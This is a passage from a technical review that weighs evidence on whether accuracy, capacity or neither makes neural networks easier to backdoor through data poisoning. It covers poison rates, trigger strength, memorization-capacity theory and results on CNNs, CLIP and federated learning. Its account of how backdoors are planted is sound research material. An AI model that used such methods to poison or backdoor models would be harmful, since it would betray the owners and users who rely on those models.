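The budget curve describes one model, but an earlier, less precise analysis by Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, covers any learning method. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrinks at least as fast as a clean model's error as the dataset grows. Success depends on the poison rate, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of the clean data.

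For Gaussian data and a fixed poison rate, Wang and colleagues show that the trigger's size must grow as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples. The trigger has to move poisoned points beyond the tails of the clean data, or the two overlap and their labels conflict. Going from ten thousand samples to a hundred million raises the required size by only about 41%. If the clean data have no spread in some direction, a trigger of any size along that direction succeeds.

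They leave open what happens when the poison rate shrinks towards zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on both the data and the learning method. The two budget curves are an example of such dependence. With identical data and poison, the exponent changes from $-1/2$ to $-1/4$ when the model can learn a feature.

The bounds of Wang and colleagues depend on the learner's average error on the poisoned data as a whole. Their upper bound on the error for triggered inputs is roughly that average divided by the poison rate, plus a term for the overlap. A learner that fits the poisoned data better therefore has smaller upper bounds on its error for both clean and triggered inputs. This is nearly a tautology, because triggered inputs are part of the poisoned data, and it doesn't show that better learners are generally easier to backdoor. At a poison rate of 1%, a model could get every triggered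 input wrong from the attacker's point of view and add only one percentage point to its average error, so high benign accuracy is compatible with the attack either succeeding or failing.

The formula in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that triggers need the least strength in directions where the clean data vary least. If the data have standard deviation $s$ along an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a trigger in that direction has $T = 1/s$, and the required strength is proportional to $1/T$. The paper's commentary mistakenly says that triggers need less strength in directions of large variance. Its image experiments used the direction of greatest variance, where the required strength is highest according to its own formula.

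### Trigger strength can create a link with accuracy

Wang and colleagues also ran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, poisoning 5% of the data and varying only the brightness of the trigger. Increasing the trigger's pixel value from 1 to 30 out of 255 raised benign accuracy from 82% to 93% and the attack success rate (ASR) from 51% to 99%. A faint trigger makes poisoned images look like clean ones with wrong labels, which interferes with learning both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Pooling results across trigger strengths could therefore produce a positive correlation between accuracy and ASR that is unrelated to model quality.

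The correlation can also turn negative. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can choose any trigger strength for the training data but must use a fixed, weaker trigger at test time, as when the size of a sticker limits what a camera can pick up. As the training trigger gets stronger, benign accuracy keeps rising, but ASR peaks and then falls. The model can classify a very strong training trigger with only slight sensitivity to it, so the weaker test trigger has too little effect. Flynn and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers and observe the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, averaged over 25 runs. The quadratic-neuron model differs in that its training and test triggers always have the same strength.

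Flynn and colleagues' analysis also qualifies the result that poisoning leaves benign accuracy almost unchanged. With a finite dataset, the fitted weights contain random error, which accounts for about 20% of the variance of the model's scores in their CIFAR-10 calculation. They show that the rise in benign accuracy depends on this error and disappears from the theory when the sample is infinite. The quadratic-neuron analysis assumes an infinite sample, so it cannot show this kind of change.

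### From one neuron to real networks

The model's biggest simplification is fixing the feature direction by hand. The paper tests this by training $u$ together with all the other parameters for $S = 1.5$ and $\pi = 0.1$. The overlap between the learned direction and $u^*$ (1 would be perfect alignment) was 0.95 when the trigger moved inputs by 4 standard deviations and 0.64 when it moved them by 16. ASR was within 0.03 of the highest value any direction could give. This supports the simplification, but only at a high poison fraction and without the noise of a finite sample.

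A model in which the features emerge from training gives a related result. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, follow gradient descent in a small two-layer network. Each clean image contains one of $K$ patterns that identify its class, and a poisoned image also contains the trigger. Leaving out image noise, they estimate how many steps the network needs to learn each pattern. The trigger comes first if

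$$\left(\frac{\text{size of trigger}}{\text{size of class pattern}}\right)^3 \gg \frac{1}{K \times \text{poison rate}}.$$

With ten class patterns and a poison rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so the trigger has to be well over twice the size of a class pattern. The number of patterns matters because each appears in only a fraction of the clean images, whereas every poisoned image contains the same trigger. If we treat the condition as a budget curve, trigger size would scale as the poison rate to the power $-1/3$, between the two exponents of the quadratic-neuron paper. The comparison is loose because Li and Liu analyse when the network learns the trigger, not the weakest trigger for a given ASR. It does suggest that the quadratic neuron's exact exponent of $-1/4$ need not hold for other networks.

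The paper also concludes that security audits based on lazy training will underestimate how vulnerable real networks are. That is plausible for a fixed trigger pattern, but lazy approximations can also be used to find strong attacks. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, used such an approximation to optimise the poisoned samples. In one experiment on a real network, their attack reached an ASR of 90% with a tenth as many poisoned samples as the baseline needed.

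This theory is difficult to reconcile with the feature-extraction view because the learned feature detects the trigger and contributes nothing to the clean task. Vulnerability depends on how free the model is to form that feature, not on how good its features are for ordinary classification. The architectures in most experiments, such as ResNet and VGG, can all learn features. The theory explains why they should be easier to backdoor than a model with a frozen representation, but it does not predict which of them is most vulnerable.

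The paper gives partial evidence against attributing the feature learner's vulnerability to a richer set of possible rules, an explanation similar to memorization capacity. It considers a model that keeps the quadratic term, which the linear model lacks, but fixes $u$ at a random direction. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.04 with $u^*$. The quadratic term starts to make the attack easier only when the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$, which is 0.32 at $\pi = 0.01$ and 0.10 at $\pi = 0.0001$. A neuron with a random fixed feature therefore behaves almost like the linear model, even though training fits as many parameters as it does with $u^*$.

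## The view that capacity matters, not accuracy

On the capacity view, a model is vulnerable because it has room to learn the backdoor as an extra rule. Larger models have more room and are usually more accurate, so accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) would rise together even if accuracy had no effect. The view has a precise theory behind it, but the experiments usually cited for it rarely separate the effects of capacity and accuracy.

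### Memorization capacity

Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum define memorization capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. It is roughly the number of separate groups of abnormal inputs that a model could label in any way while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly.

Formally, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that the model can represent, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean inputs and $h^*$ the true classifier, which belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k \in \{-1, +1\}$, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

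$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1.$$

The second condition means that memorising the sets does not reduce benign accuracy. The capacity is at most the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, a standard measure of richness that gives the largest number of points that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way.

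To apply this to backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only sets that a trigger can produce, each consisting of all the inputs outside the target class with the trigger added. They assume that the learner picks a classifier with as few training errors as possible. If the capacity is at least 1, some trigger works, however much clean data the owner adds. It is enough for the number of poisoned samples to be of the order of

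$$\frac{\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

for an ASR of at least $1-\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets their definition of success. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

### One problem with room for a backdoor and one without

A small example shows where the room for a backdoor comes from. Suppose each input has two coordinates, and a linear classifier predicts the positive class when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$. All the clean inputs lie on the horizontal axis between $-R$ and $R$, and the true label is the sign of $x_1$. Classifying the clean inputs correctly requires $w_1$ to be positive but doesn't constrain $w_2$, because $x_2$ is always zero.

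The attacker moves some positive inputs up by $\eta$ and labels them negative. With $w_1 = 1$, any $w_2$ below $-R/\eta$ gives the shifted inputs the negative label, and benign accuracy stays at 100%. With $w_2 = 0$, the shifted inputs keep the positive label. The model can therefore label them either way, so its capacity is at least 1. More generally, Manoj and Blum prove that a linear classifier has a capacity of at least $d - s$ when the clean data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions. The corner pixel in *BadNets* was an unused dimension, since it was dark in every original digit. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, even a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker need not know which dimensions the data use.

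Now suppose that the clean inputs fill a disc around the origin, with the same vertical boundary between the classes, and that triggered inputs must also stay inside the disc. To give a triggered input the wrong label, the classifier has to tilt its boundary, which also mislabels the clean inputs in a wedge of the disc, so the capacity is zero. Both problems use the same classifier with the same two parameters, so the difference in vulnerability comes entirely from the data.

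Another of their examples is closer to the everyday idea of spare capacity. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label switches $s$ times across that range, and the model's output can switch up to $d$ times. Memorising one extra point takes at most two extra switches, so the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. If the true label switches once and the model can switch seven times, the model has room for at least three backdoors. This room grows as the model gets richer and shrinks as the task gets harder.

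*Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a backdoor that increases a model's energy use. It suggests that relatively shallow models have difficulty learning both the ordinary task and the backdoor on Tiny ImageNet, a varied dataset with 200 classes. It cites a baseline accuracy of only 73% as evidence, so here too low accuracy accompanies limited capacity.

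### What the theorem leaves open for deep networks

The theory covers two-class problems in which some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is always right. It supports the capacity view by showing that, under these assumptions, spare capacity is necessary and sufficient for a backdoor. But every successful attack in the theory leaves benign accuracy essentially perfect, so the theory cannot compare accurate victim models with inaccurate ones or rule out an effect of accuracy.

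The theorem also distinguishes only between a capacity of zero and a capacity of at least one, and deep networks probably all fall in the second group. Large networks can fit training sets with random labels, which suggests that they have ample capacity to learn one more rule. If so, the theorem implies that an attacker with enough poisoned samples can backdoor any of them, but it doesn't show which are more vulnerable. The number of poisoned samples that it shows to be sufficient increases with the VC dimension. Fewer samples may be enough, so this doesn't show that richer models are harder to backdoor, but it also doesn't support the claim that they need less poison.

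A capacity of zero rules out only backdoors that don't lower benign accuracy. If one clean input in a million falls inside the wedge, the capacity is still zero, but a backdoor there would lower benign accuracy by just 0.0001 percentage points. The linear model in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* is a related case outside the theory's assumptions. Its Gaussian data extend in every direction, yet a strong enough trigger still works.

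Finally, capacity depends on how the owner trains the model, because limiting the size of the weights reduces capacity without removing any parameters. In the two-coordinate problem, a faint trigger (small $\eta$) requires a very large weight $w_2$. Manoj and Blum show that if the owner limits the size of the weights and the trigger is small compared with the gap between the classes, no permitted classifier can fit both the clean data and enough poisoned samples with the required margin. The training loss then stays above zero, so the owner can tell that something is wrong with the data.

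### Four architectures with mostly frozen features

Abad and colleagues ran the most extensive experiment behind the capacity view. They adapted four networks pretrained on ImageNet to poisoned versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The poison rates were 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. Most runs used a square patch as the trigger, in three sizes, five positions and up to three colours. Others used one of two triggers that cover the whole image, either a faint pattern tailored to each picture or a slight warp. They repeated every setting five times, for a reported total of 11,120 poisoned models and 60 clean ones.

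VGG was the most vulnerable network in most settings, especially on CIFAR-10 and at the lowest poison rate. AlexNet, the oldest of the four designs, was the most robust on all three datasets. Abad and colleagues argue that VGG was vulnerable because it has the most neurons, and they conclude that large models can encode more patterns even from a very small part of the data.

Accuracy does not explain this ranking, since ResNet was more accurate than VGG on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Parameter counts do not explain it either. The accuracies below are for clean models, and the parameter counts are calculated from the standard PyTorch layer sizes.

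| Network | Parameters in total | Parameters trained on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 144 million | 52,000 | 93.02% | 72.66% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 172,000 | 96.88% | 83.96% |
| GoogLeNet | 7 million | 25,000 | 92.54% | 70.07% |
| AlexNet | 61 million | 55 million | 85.17% | 21.73% |

AlexNet is about as large as ResNet-152 and roughly nine times as large as GoogLeNet, yet it was more robust than either. The two middle columns differ so much because Abad and colleagues froze most of each network. In VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet, they trained only the final layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In AlexNet, they retrained all the fully connected layers at the end. So the most robust network had about a thousand times as many trainable parameters as the most vulnerable one.

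With most layers frozen, the victim model could do little more than reweight and rescale its pretrained features' existing responses to the patch. VGG's high ASR may therefore reflect how strongly those features respond to a small square, rather than the network's capacity. VGG also passes a grid of responses to its final layers, so a patch in one corner has its own inputs to those layers, whereas ResNet and GoogLeNet first average over the whole image. The grid cannot be the full explanation, because AlexNet passes one on too. In TrojanZoo, where the attacker trained the whole network, a smaller VGG ranked last of three.

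Abad and colleagues tested AlexNet further because it had been robust to the attack. When they froze everything except its last layer, the ASR was close to zero. They then unfroze the network step by step on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in most settings the attack began to work once the whole block of fully connected layers was unfrozen. They infer from this that AlexNet's resistance is "not merely its smaller capacity". AlexNet's final layers closely resemble VGG's, but the two networks apply dropout, which switches off random units during training, at different points. Abad and colleagues tentatively suggest that this difference explains AlexNet's resistance, but say that more experiments are needed.

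On TinyImageNet, they also had to unfreeze part of AlexNet's feature extractor to make the attack more effective. This lowered benign accuracy from about 46% to 21.73%. The same architecture became less accurate but easier to backdoor, which is the study's best evidence that accuracy itself doesn't make a model vulnerable. The result fits the capacity view and the feature-learning theory equally well, because unfreezing those layers lets more of the network adapt to the trigger and also lets the internal representation change.

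Trigger size often mattered a lot too. At a poison rate of 1%, enlarging a black patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. An architecture may therefore look robust to one patch but vulnerable to a slightly larger one.

### Image-text models of different sizes

Comparing sizes of one kind of model avoids some of these problems. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studied CLIP-style models, which learn from captioned pictures. One network turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, another does the same for the caption, and training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. The attacker adds images with a small patch and captions describing the target class. If the attack works, the model places every image with the patch near that class.

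Measuring the ASR directly was expensive. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each setting, which took nearly 10,000 GPU hours for one graph. For their tests of model size, they instead trained eight models per setting and used a score that varies less from run to run. The backdoor z-score compares how similar two random images look to the model with and without the patch:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity of patched pairs} - \text{mean similarity of clean pairs}}{\text{standard deviation of the similarity of clean pairs}}.$$

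In one poisoned model, clean pairs had a typical similarity of 0.1 and patched pairs 0.78, which Carlini and Terzis describe as a gap of five standard deviations. Their printed formula divides by the variance, which would give a score of about 37 here, so they must have used the standard deviation. At the same poison rate of 0.01%, the model assigned the target label to about half of the patched images when classifying them by comparison with text descriptions. A score near 5 therefore indicates that the backdoor works, but not necessarily that it works nearly every time.

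They then shrank the image-text model and repeated the attack:

| Parameters | Backdoor z-score |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The attack never succeeded |
| 5 million | As high as 5.4 in some runs, as low as 0.3 in others |
| 30 million | Between 5.1 and 5.9 in every run |

Carlini and Terzis conclude that the attack succeeds consistently once a model has sufficient capacity. But the attack was inconsistent at 5 million parameters, even though a model of that size can hold the backdoor. A score of 5.4 at that size is within the range of the largest model, yet other runs failed with scores of 0.3. In this range, size seems to have affected how reliably models learned the backdoor, and insufficient capacity could explain only the failures at 1 million parameters.

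Even those failures may have another explanation, because the z-score depends on how well the model separates clean images. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the score in the example above could not have exceeded about 6.6. If a hypothetical weak model produced similar features for most images, with a mean similarity of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its score could never exceed 2.5, even if the patch gave all images identical features. A poor feature extractor can thus look robust by this measure. The graph's caption describes the easier targets as "Larger (and more accurate) models", and the experiment varies both properties at once.

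With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked about equally well whether the training set had 50,000 examples or 3 million. If the ordinary task competed with the backdoor for capacity in the full-sized model, sixty times as much clean data should have made the attack harder. With only 75 poisoned images, the attack did weaken at 2 and 3 million examples. The result with 300 poisoned images agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the number of poisoned samples matters, not the amount of clean data.

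### Narrow and wide networks in federated learning

Width is a better way to vary capacity, since an experimenter can change it without changing the rest of the design. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) varied width in federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a few users train copies of the model on their own devices, and a server averages the results. An attacker who controls one device can send back a poisoned copy.

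Their backdoors use rare but natural inputs instead of an added pattern. For CIFAR-10, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The training set used 196 photographs and the test set used 49 others, along with three rotated copies of each. For a task that classified tweets as positive or negative, the attacker collected favourable tweets that mentioned the film director Yorgos Lanthimos and labelled them negative.

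Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested an earlier suggestion, which they say lacked evidence, that excess capacity helps an attacker. On CIFAR-10, they compared a small VGG network with a wide version and a thin version. The thin version had half the usual number of channels in each convolutional layer, which removes about three quarters of the weights between such layers. The backdoor was easier to insert in the wide network and harder to insert in the thin one.

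For the tweets, they used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. They varied the size of its word vectors and internal state together from 25 to 200. The attack worked easily at 100 and 200 and became harder at 50 and 25. With a vocabulary of 135,071 words, the word vectors alone have about 27 million parameters at the largest size and 3.4 million at the smallest.

These comparisons are cleaner than those between VGG and AlexNet, and they agree across images and text. But the results are given only as curves over training rounds, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The smaller models also did worse on the ordinary task, as Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues acknowledge. A thin network might resist the backdoor because it lacks the capacity to learn an exception for one airline, or because it cannot recognise the airline's planes.

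The type of backdoor may also make capacity look more important than it usually is. A bright square is the same in every poisoned image, so a simple rule covers all of them. A Southwest plane's appearance varies with angle, distance and background, and it looks much like the planes the model must still classify correctly. Learning to treat Southwest planes differently probably takes more capacity than learning the square, so extra width might help less with an ordinary trigger like the square.

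The paper's theory also contains a capacity condition. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues prove that if small changes to the chosen inputs can make a network misclassify them, then changing the weights of a single layer can plant a backdoor that makes the network misclassify those inputs unaltered. The proof applies to fully connected networks and requires the layer's responses to all the clean and backdoor examples to be linearly independent. That is possible only if the layer receives at least as many signals as there are examples, so a training set of 50,000 images would require an extremely wide layer. Like the theorem about memorization capacity, the result shows that a backdoor exists when there is enough capacity, but not how readily ordinary training would find it.

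### Comparisons that separate capacity from accuracy

A comparison can separate the two explanations only if capacity and accuracy do not rise together. They did rise together in the experiments on image-text models and network width. Abad and colleagues tested four architectures, which allow a few better comparisons, but their results conflict. VGG has more parameters than ResNet, is less accurate on CIFAR-10 and was easier to backdoor at low poison rates, which supports the capacity explanation. ResNet and AlexNet have almost the same number of parameters, and the more accurate ResNet was easier to backdoor, which supports accuracy or something related to it.

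In their MNIST experiments, accuracy barely varied because the task is so easy that all four clean networks scored between 98.50% and 99.09%. AlexNet was still the most robust. With the two smaller patch sizes, its ASR in one set of runs stayed around 10%, about what a trigger with no effect would produce. With the largest patch, it reached 80% in some cases. Neither accuracy nor total size can explain AlexNet's resistance here.

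*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) compares a plain neural network with a neuro-symbolic model, which combines a network with explicit logical rules. In one setting, the two had nearly equal benign accuracy (98.3% for the plain network and 98.6% for the neuro-symbolic model), but the plain network had an ASR of 99.8% and the neuro-symbolic model had an ASR of 6.4%. The gap depended on the poison rate. In the settings with the same benign task and accuracies near 98%, neither model learned the trigger at poison rates of 0.5% and 1%. At 2%, the plain network's results for one target label varied widely between runs.

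This comparison does not vary width or depth, so it provides little evidence about the effect of parameter count. It fits better with capacity in Manoj and Blum's sense, since logical rules can restrict which input-output relations a model can represent. But the rules also change how the model learns from its labels, which could weaken the attack even if the model had the capacity to learn the backdoor. A direct test of the capacity view would train one architecture at several widths, on a task where all of them reach the same benign accuracy, and measure how many poisoned samples are needed to backdoor each one.

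## The view that there is no fixed link

Some results suggest that neither accuracy nor capacity reliably predicts how easily a model learns a backdoor. In some experiments the more accurate model is easier to backdoor, in others it is harder, and sometimes the ranking changes when the attacker switches triggers. Sceptics can also object that most comparisons cover only three or four architectures, often at poison rates where nearly every attack works. The counterexamples show that the link isn't universal, although these limits make them weaker evidence too. The limits themselves mean only that nobody has established a link.

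### A negative correlation from an attack that mostly failed

The correlation of −0.457 between benign accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) in the experiments of Jin and colleagues comes from a single attack, Hibernated Backdoor, one of four older attacks they ran for comparison. They study backdoors that lie dormant in a pretrained model until the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. The model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the victim's task was to classify images from RESISC, a set of remote-sensing photographs in 45 classes. The correlation is between the poisoned model's accuracy on that task before the victim's fine-tuning and its ASR afterwards, over five training runs.

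The reported p-value of 0.0145 implies about 28 data points. If all 28 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.71 to −0.10, and accuracy would account for about a fifth of the variation in ASR. But the points come from only five runs, so they are not all independent, and the real uncertainty is larger.

The attack also barely worked, with an ASR after fine-tuning that stayed below 20% and averaged 12.3%. A trigger with no effect would score about 2% on 45 classes. The correlation therefore describes differences among weak backdoors. On the same network and task, the attack that Jin and colleagues designed had an average ASR of 87% and a correlation of +0.541. The two correlations together support the sceptical view better than the negative one alone, because the sign changed with the attack while architecture and data stayed the same.

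Jin and colleagues conclude that learning the benign task is necessary for their own attack but not sufficient for attacks of this kind. Hibernated Backdoor supports the claim that it is not sufficient, since its model reached 68% benign accuracy during poisoning and the attack still failed. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker. The other three attacks left benign accuracy below 8% during poisoning and had low ASRs after fine-tuning, but they also differ from the successful attack in their triggers and training. A positive correlation between benign accuracy and backdoor strength does not show that the attack fails when the model hasn't learned the benign task.

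The victim could not use this correlation to screen models, because it concerns accuracy while the attacker is still working on the model. The released model scores about 2% on RESISC, which is chance level. After fine-tuning, ResNet-50's benign accuracy was between 92.5% and 93.1% for all four attacks that target a particular class, but their attack success rates ranged from 2% to 87%.

### Better backbones with lower attack success

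A stronger counterexample is that, under the attack that worked, backbones more accurate than ResNet-50 had lower flip rates. On UC Merced, another set of remote-sensing photographs, ResNet-50 had a benign accuracy of 89.0% and a flip rate of 87.5%, compared with 92.3% and 48.9% for CLIP and 91.3% and 39.7% for DINOv2. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the fine-tuning data, accuracy rose from 88.0% with ResNet-50 to 99.3% with DINOv2, while the flip rate fell from 71.8% to 40.5%. Two of the older attacks also had much lower flip rates on DINOv2 than on ResNet-50 in the same test.

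The flip rate excludes ordinary mistakes, so they cannot explain these gaps. The result also fits poorly with the capacity view, because the CLIP image network has about 86 million parameters and ResNet-50 has about 26 million. But the backbones also differ in their pretraining, and the attack has to survive fine-tuning after the model learns it. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP was harder to backdoor because its internal representations shift more during clean fine-tuning. If so, CLIP may learn the trigger as easily as ResNet-50 and then lose it.

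The CLIP and DINOv2 models in these experiments are both vision transformers. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, also report lower ASR on a transformer than on convolutional networks. They attacked models trained on ImageNet, with a separate trigger for each of its 1,000 classes. The column headings give benign accuracy, and the other figures are ASRs.

| Poison rate | ResNet-50 (75% accurate) | ResNet-18 (70%) | Vision transformer (61%) |
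|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 79.4% | 72.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.39% | 90.7% | 85.8% | 57.7% |
| 0.62% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

At the two lower poison rates, the three models rank in the same order by ASR as by benign accuracy. The transformer ranks last on both, so it may look safer because it is less accurate, not because its architecture is newer. Lin and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's advantage over ResNet-18 to its better representations, which is the feature-extraction view.

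The choice of triggers may also explain the transformer's low ASR. Lin and colleagues tuned their triggers on a pretrained ResNet-18, and they suggest that such triggers transfer only partly to a transformer because it represents images differently. The transformer may also have been poorly trained. Transformers aren't always less accurate, since a vision transformer was the most accurate of four architectures on every dataset in *BackdoorBench*. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* reported its highest ASR on a transformer, so the evidence on transformers is mixed.

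### Equal accuracy and unequal attack success

If benign accuracy determined vulnerability, equally accurate models should be equally vulnerable. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, such as sunglasses and a bandana, and used each object as a trigger for face recognition. They tested three networks pretrained on faces, fine-tuning only the last two layers. When trained on clean data, all three recognised 99% or 100% of the test faces.

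At a poison rate of 25%, five of the seven objects gave an ASR of at least 94% on every network. Clip-on earrings were the hardest trigger, and strips of white tape also separated the networks:

| Network | Benign accuracy, clean model | Benign accuracy, earring backdoor | ASR, earrings | ASR, white tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 92% | 69% | 98% |
| DenseNet | 100% | 63% | 85% | 81% |
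| ResNet50 | 99% | 89% | 58% | 95% |

The ASR for earrings ranged from 58% to 85% across networks, even though the clean models were almost equally accurate. The networks' ranking also depended on the object, with DenseNet having the highest ASR for earrings and the lowest for tape. Wenger and colleagues found that the networks rely mostly on the centre of the face, which makes an object at its edge a poor trigger. How well a trigger works may therefore depend on which part of the image each network relies on, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure.

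DenseNet's 85% ASR may partly reflect ordinary errors, because the earring backdoor lowered its benign accuracy by 37 points. If all those errors went to the attacker's target person, the model would assign about 47% of ordinary faces to that person (the 37% it got wrong plus the 10% that really were that person). The same calculation gives at most 18% for VGG16 and 21% for ResNet50. Subtracting these figures from the ASRs leaves 38 points for DenseNet, 51 for VGG16 and 37 for ResNet50. This is a worst case, since the errors may have been spread over several people, but the ranking for earrings could change under a score that excludes ordinary mistakes.

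Wenger and colleagues also trained the networks at different learning rates, choosing each so that training converged, and DenseNet's was a thousand times VGG16's. The experiment is good evidence that clean accuracy alone doesn't determine ASR, but not that architecture caused the difference in ASR.

### Two opposite rankings for VGG

In TrojanZoo, VGG was the least vulnerable of three architectures, while Abad and colleagues found it the most vulnerable of four. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

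| | TrojanZoo | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VGG version | VGG-13 | VGG-19 |
| Other networks | ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152, GoogLeNet, AlexNet |
| Pretraining | By the attacker, who plants the backdoor | On ImageNet, before any poisoning |
| Layers of VGG trained on poisoned data | All | Final layer and batch normalisation |
| Trigger | Eight attacks, some with optimised triggers | Mostly a plain square patch |
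| Poison rate | Not a tight limit, as the attacker runs the training | 0.5% to 2% |

*BackdoorBench* has the widest comparison of architectures, which helps to narrow down the causes. It tests five attacks on VGG19-BN (VGG-19 with batch normalisation), a version of ResNet-18, and ConvNeXt-tiny (a newer convolutional network). BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, was especially effective on VGG. Blended, which adds the same faint pattern across every image, had a similar ASR on all three networks. The other three attacks, whose triggers vary with the image, generally had a lower ASR on VGG than on the other two networks.

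Without poisoning, VGG was the least accurate of the three networks on three of the benchmark's four datasets. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 44.9%, compared with 57.8% for the ResNet and 66.1% for ConvNeXt. On those three datasets, VGG was the easiest target for one kind of trigger and usually the hardest for another. *BackdoorBench* describes its observations on architecture as preliminary, but they are the most direct support for the view that the attack determines whether the link is positive or negative.

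They also show that the version of VGG cannot fully explain the contradiction, because the same VGG-19 was both the most and the least vulnerable. The trigger alone can change the ranking, and Abad and colleagues mostly used plain patches, which worked especially well on VGG in *BackdoorBench*. The difference in poison rate is a weaker explanation, because at higher rates the other networks catch up with VGG, but VGG does not fall to last place.

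Trigger type doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies, because TrojanZoo found that BadNets also depended on architecture, and VGG ranked last there. Pretraining and frozen layers are likely causes, since only in TrojanZoo could all of VGG's layers adapt to the trigger. Neither study tested VGG both with and without frozen layers. Training VGG-13 and VGG-19 both ways, with the same patch and poison rates, would show how much each factor contributes.

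### Why three or four backbones are not enough

Suppose that accuracy has nothing to do with vulnerability. A study of $k$ backbones, with no ties, will still find them in exactly the order of their accuracy with probability

$$\frac{1}{k!},$$

which falls from one in six for three backbones, as in TrojanZoo, to one in 24 for four. The exact reverse order is equally likely. With three backbones, therefore, one study in three would find a perfect relationship in one direction or the other by luck. Near misses are also common. With four backbones, the chance of matching the accuracy order apart from at most one swap between neighbours is four in 24, or one in six.

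For a claim about accurate architectures in general, the sample size is the number of architectures tested, and Abad and colleagues tested four. Training more poisoned models on the same architectures doesn't increase it. With three architectures, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, and with four it has to exceed 0.95. A study needs about 29 architectures to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

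Repeated runs are still necessary, especially at low poison rates. *BackdoorBench* reports that ASR often varies considerably between runs that poison different random sets of images. In its tests, the method of choosing the images mattered at a poison rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%. Architectures also differ most at low poison rates, so a single run per backbone could easily rank them incorrectly.

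### Attack success near 100% hides differences

Once an attack works almost every time, ASR can no longer show which model learned the trigger more easily. The results of Lin and colleagues show this happening. At a poison rate of 0.16%, ResNet-50's ASR was seven points higher than ResNet-18's. At 0.62%, the gap had vanished. (Their tests of defences imply a slightly lower figure for ResNet-18 at that rate, 91.3%, which would leave a gap of about two points.)

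Many recent benchmark results are of little use here for the same reason. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a method for detecting backdoored models on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, using settings that gave each of nine attacks an ASR of at least 98%. Testing a detector requires models with working backdoors, but these settings mean that the ASRs of the two backbones can differ by at most two points. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of at least 90% for its attack across six architectures. This shows that the attack transfers well, but not that the architectures are equally easy to backdoor, because some may need much less poison than others to reach 90%.

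Feng and colleagues compare ten attacks by the lowest poison rate that gives an ASR above 90%, which is more informative than ASR alone. This rate is 10% for WaNet, 7% for BadNets, 0.05% for Narcissus and at most 0.01% for their own attack. Attacks that all look successful by ASR can therefore differ a thousandfold in the poison they need. Applying the same measure to backbones would reveal differences that are hidden when all the ASRs are near 100%.

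Even a single threshold depends on the trigger, including patch size, so the 7% figure for BadNets applies to only one version of the attack.

### What changes along with accuracy

Even a large study with well-chosen poison rates could mislead if something else varied with accuracy. Examples include the learning rates in Wenger and colleagues' experiment and the pretraining in Jin and colleagues'. Architectures also usually differ in size, and newer ones often come with more pretraining data and a different optimiser. Any of these differences could be the cause of a high ASR in an accurate backbone.

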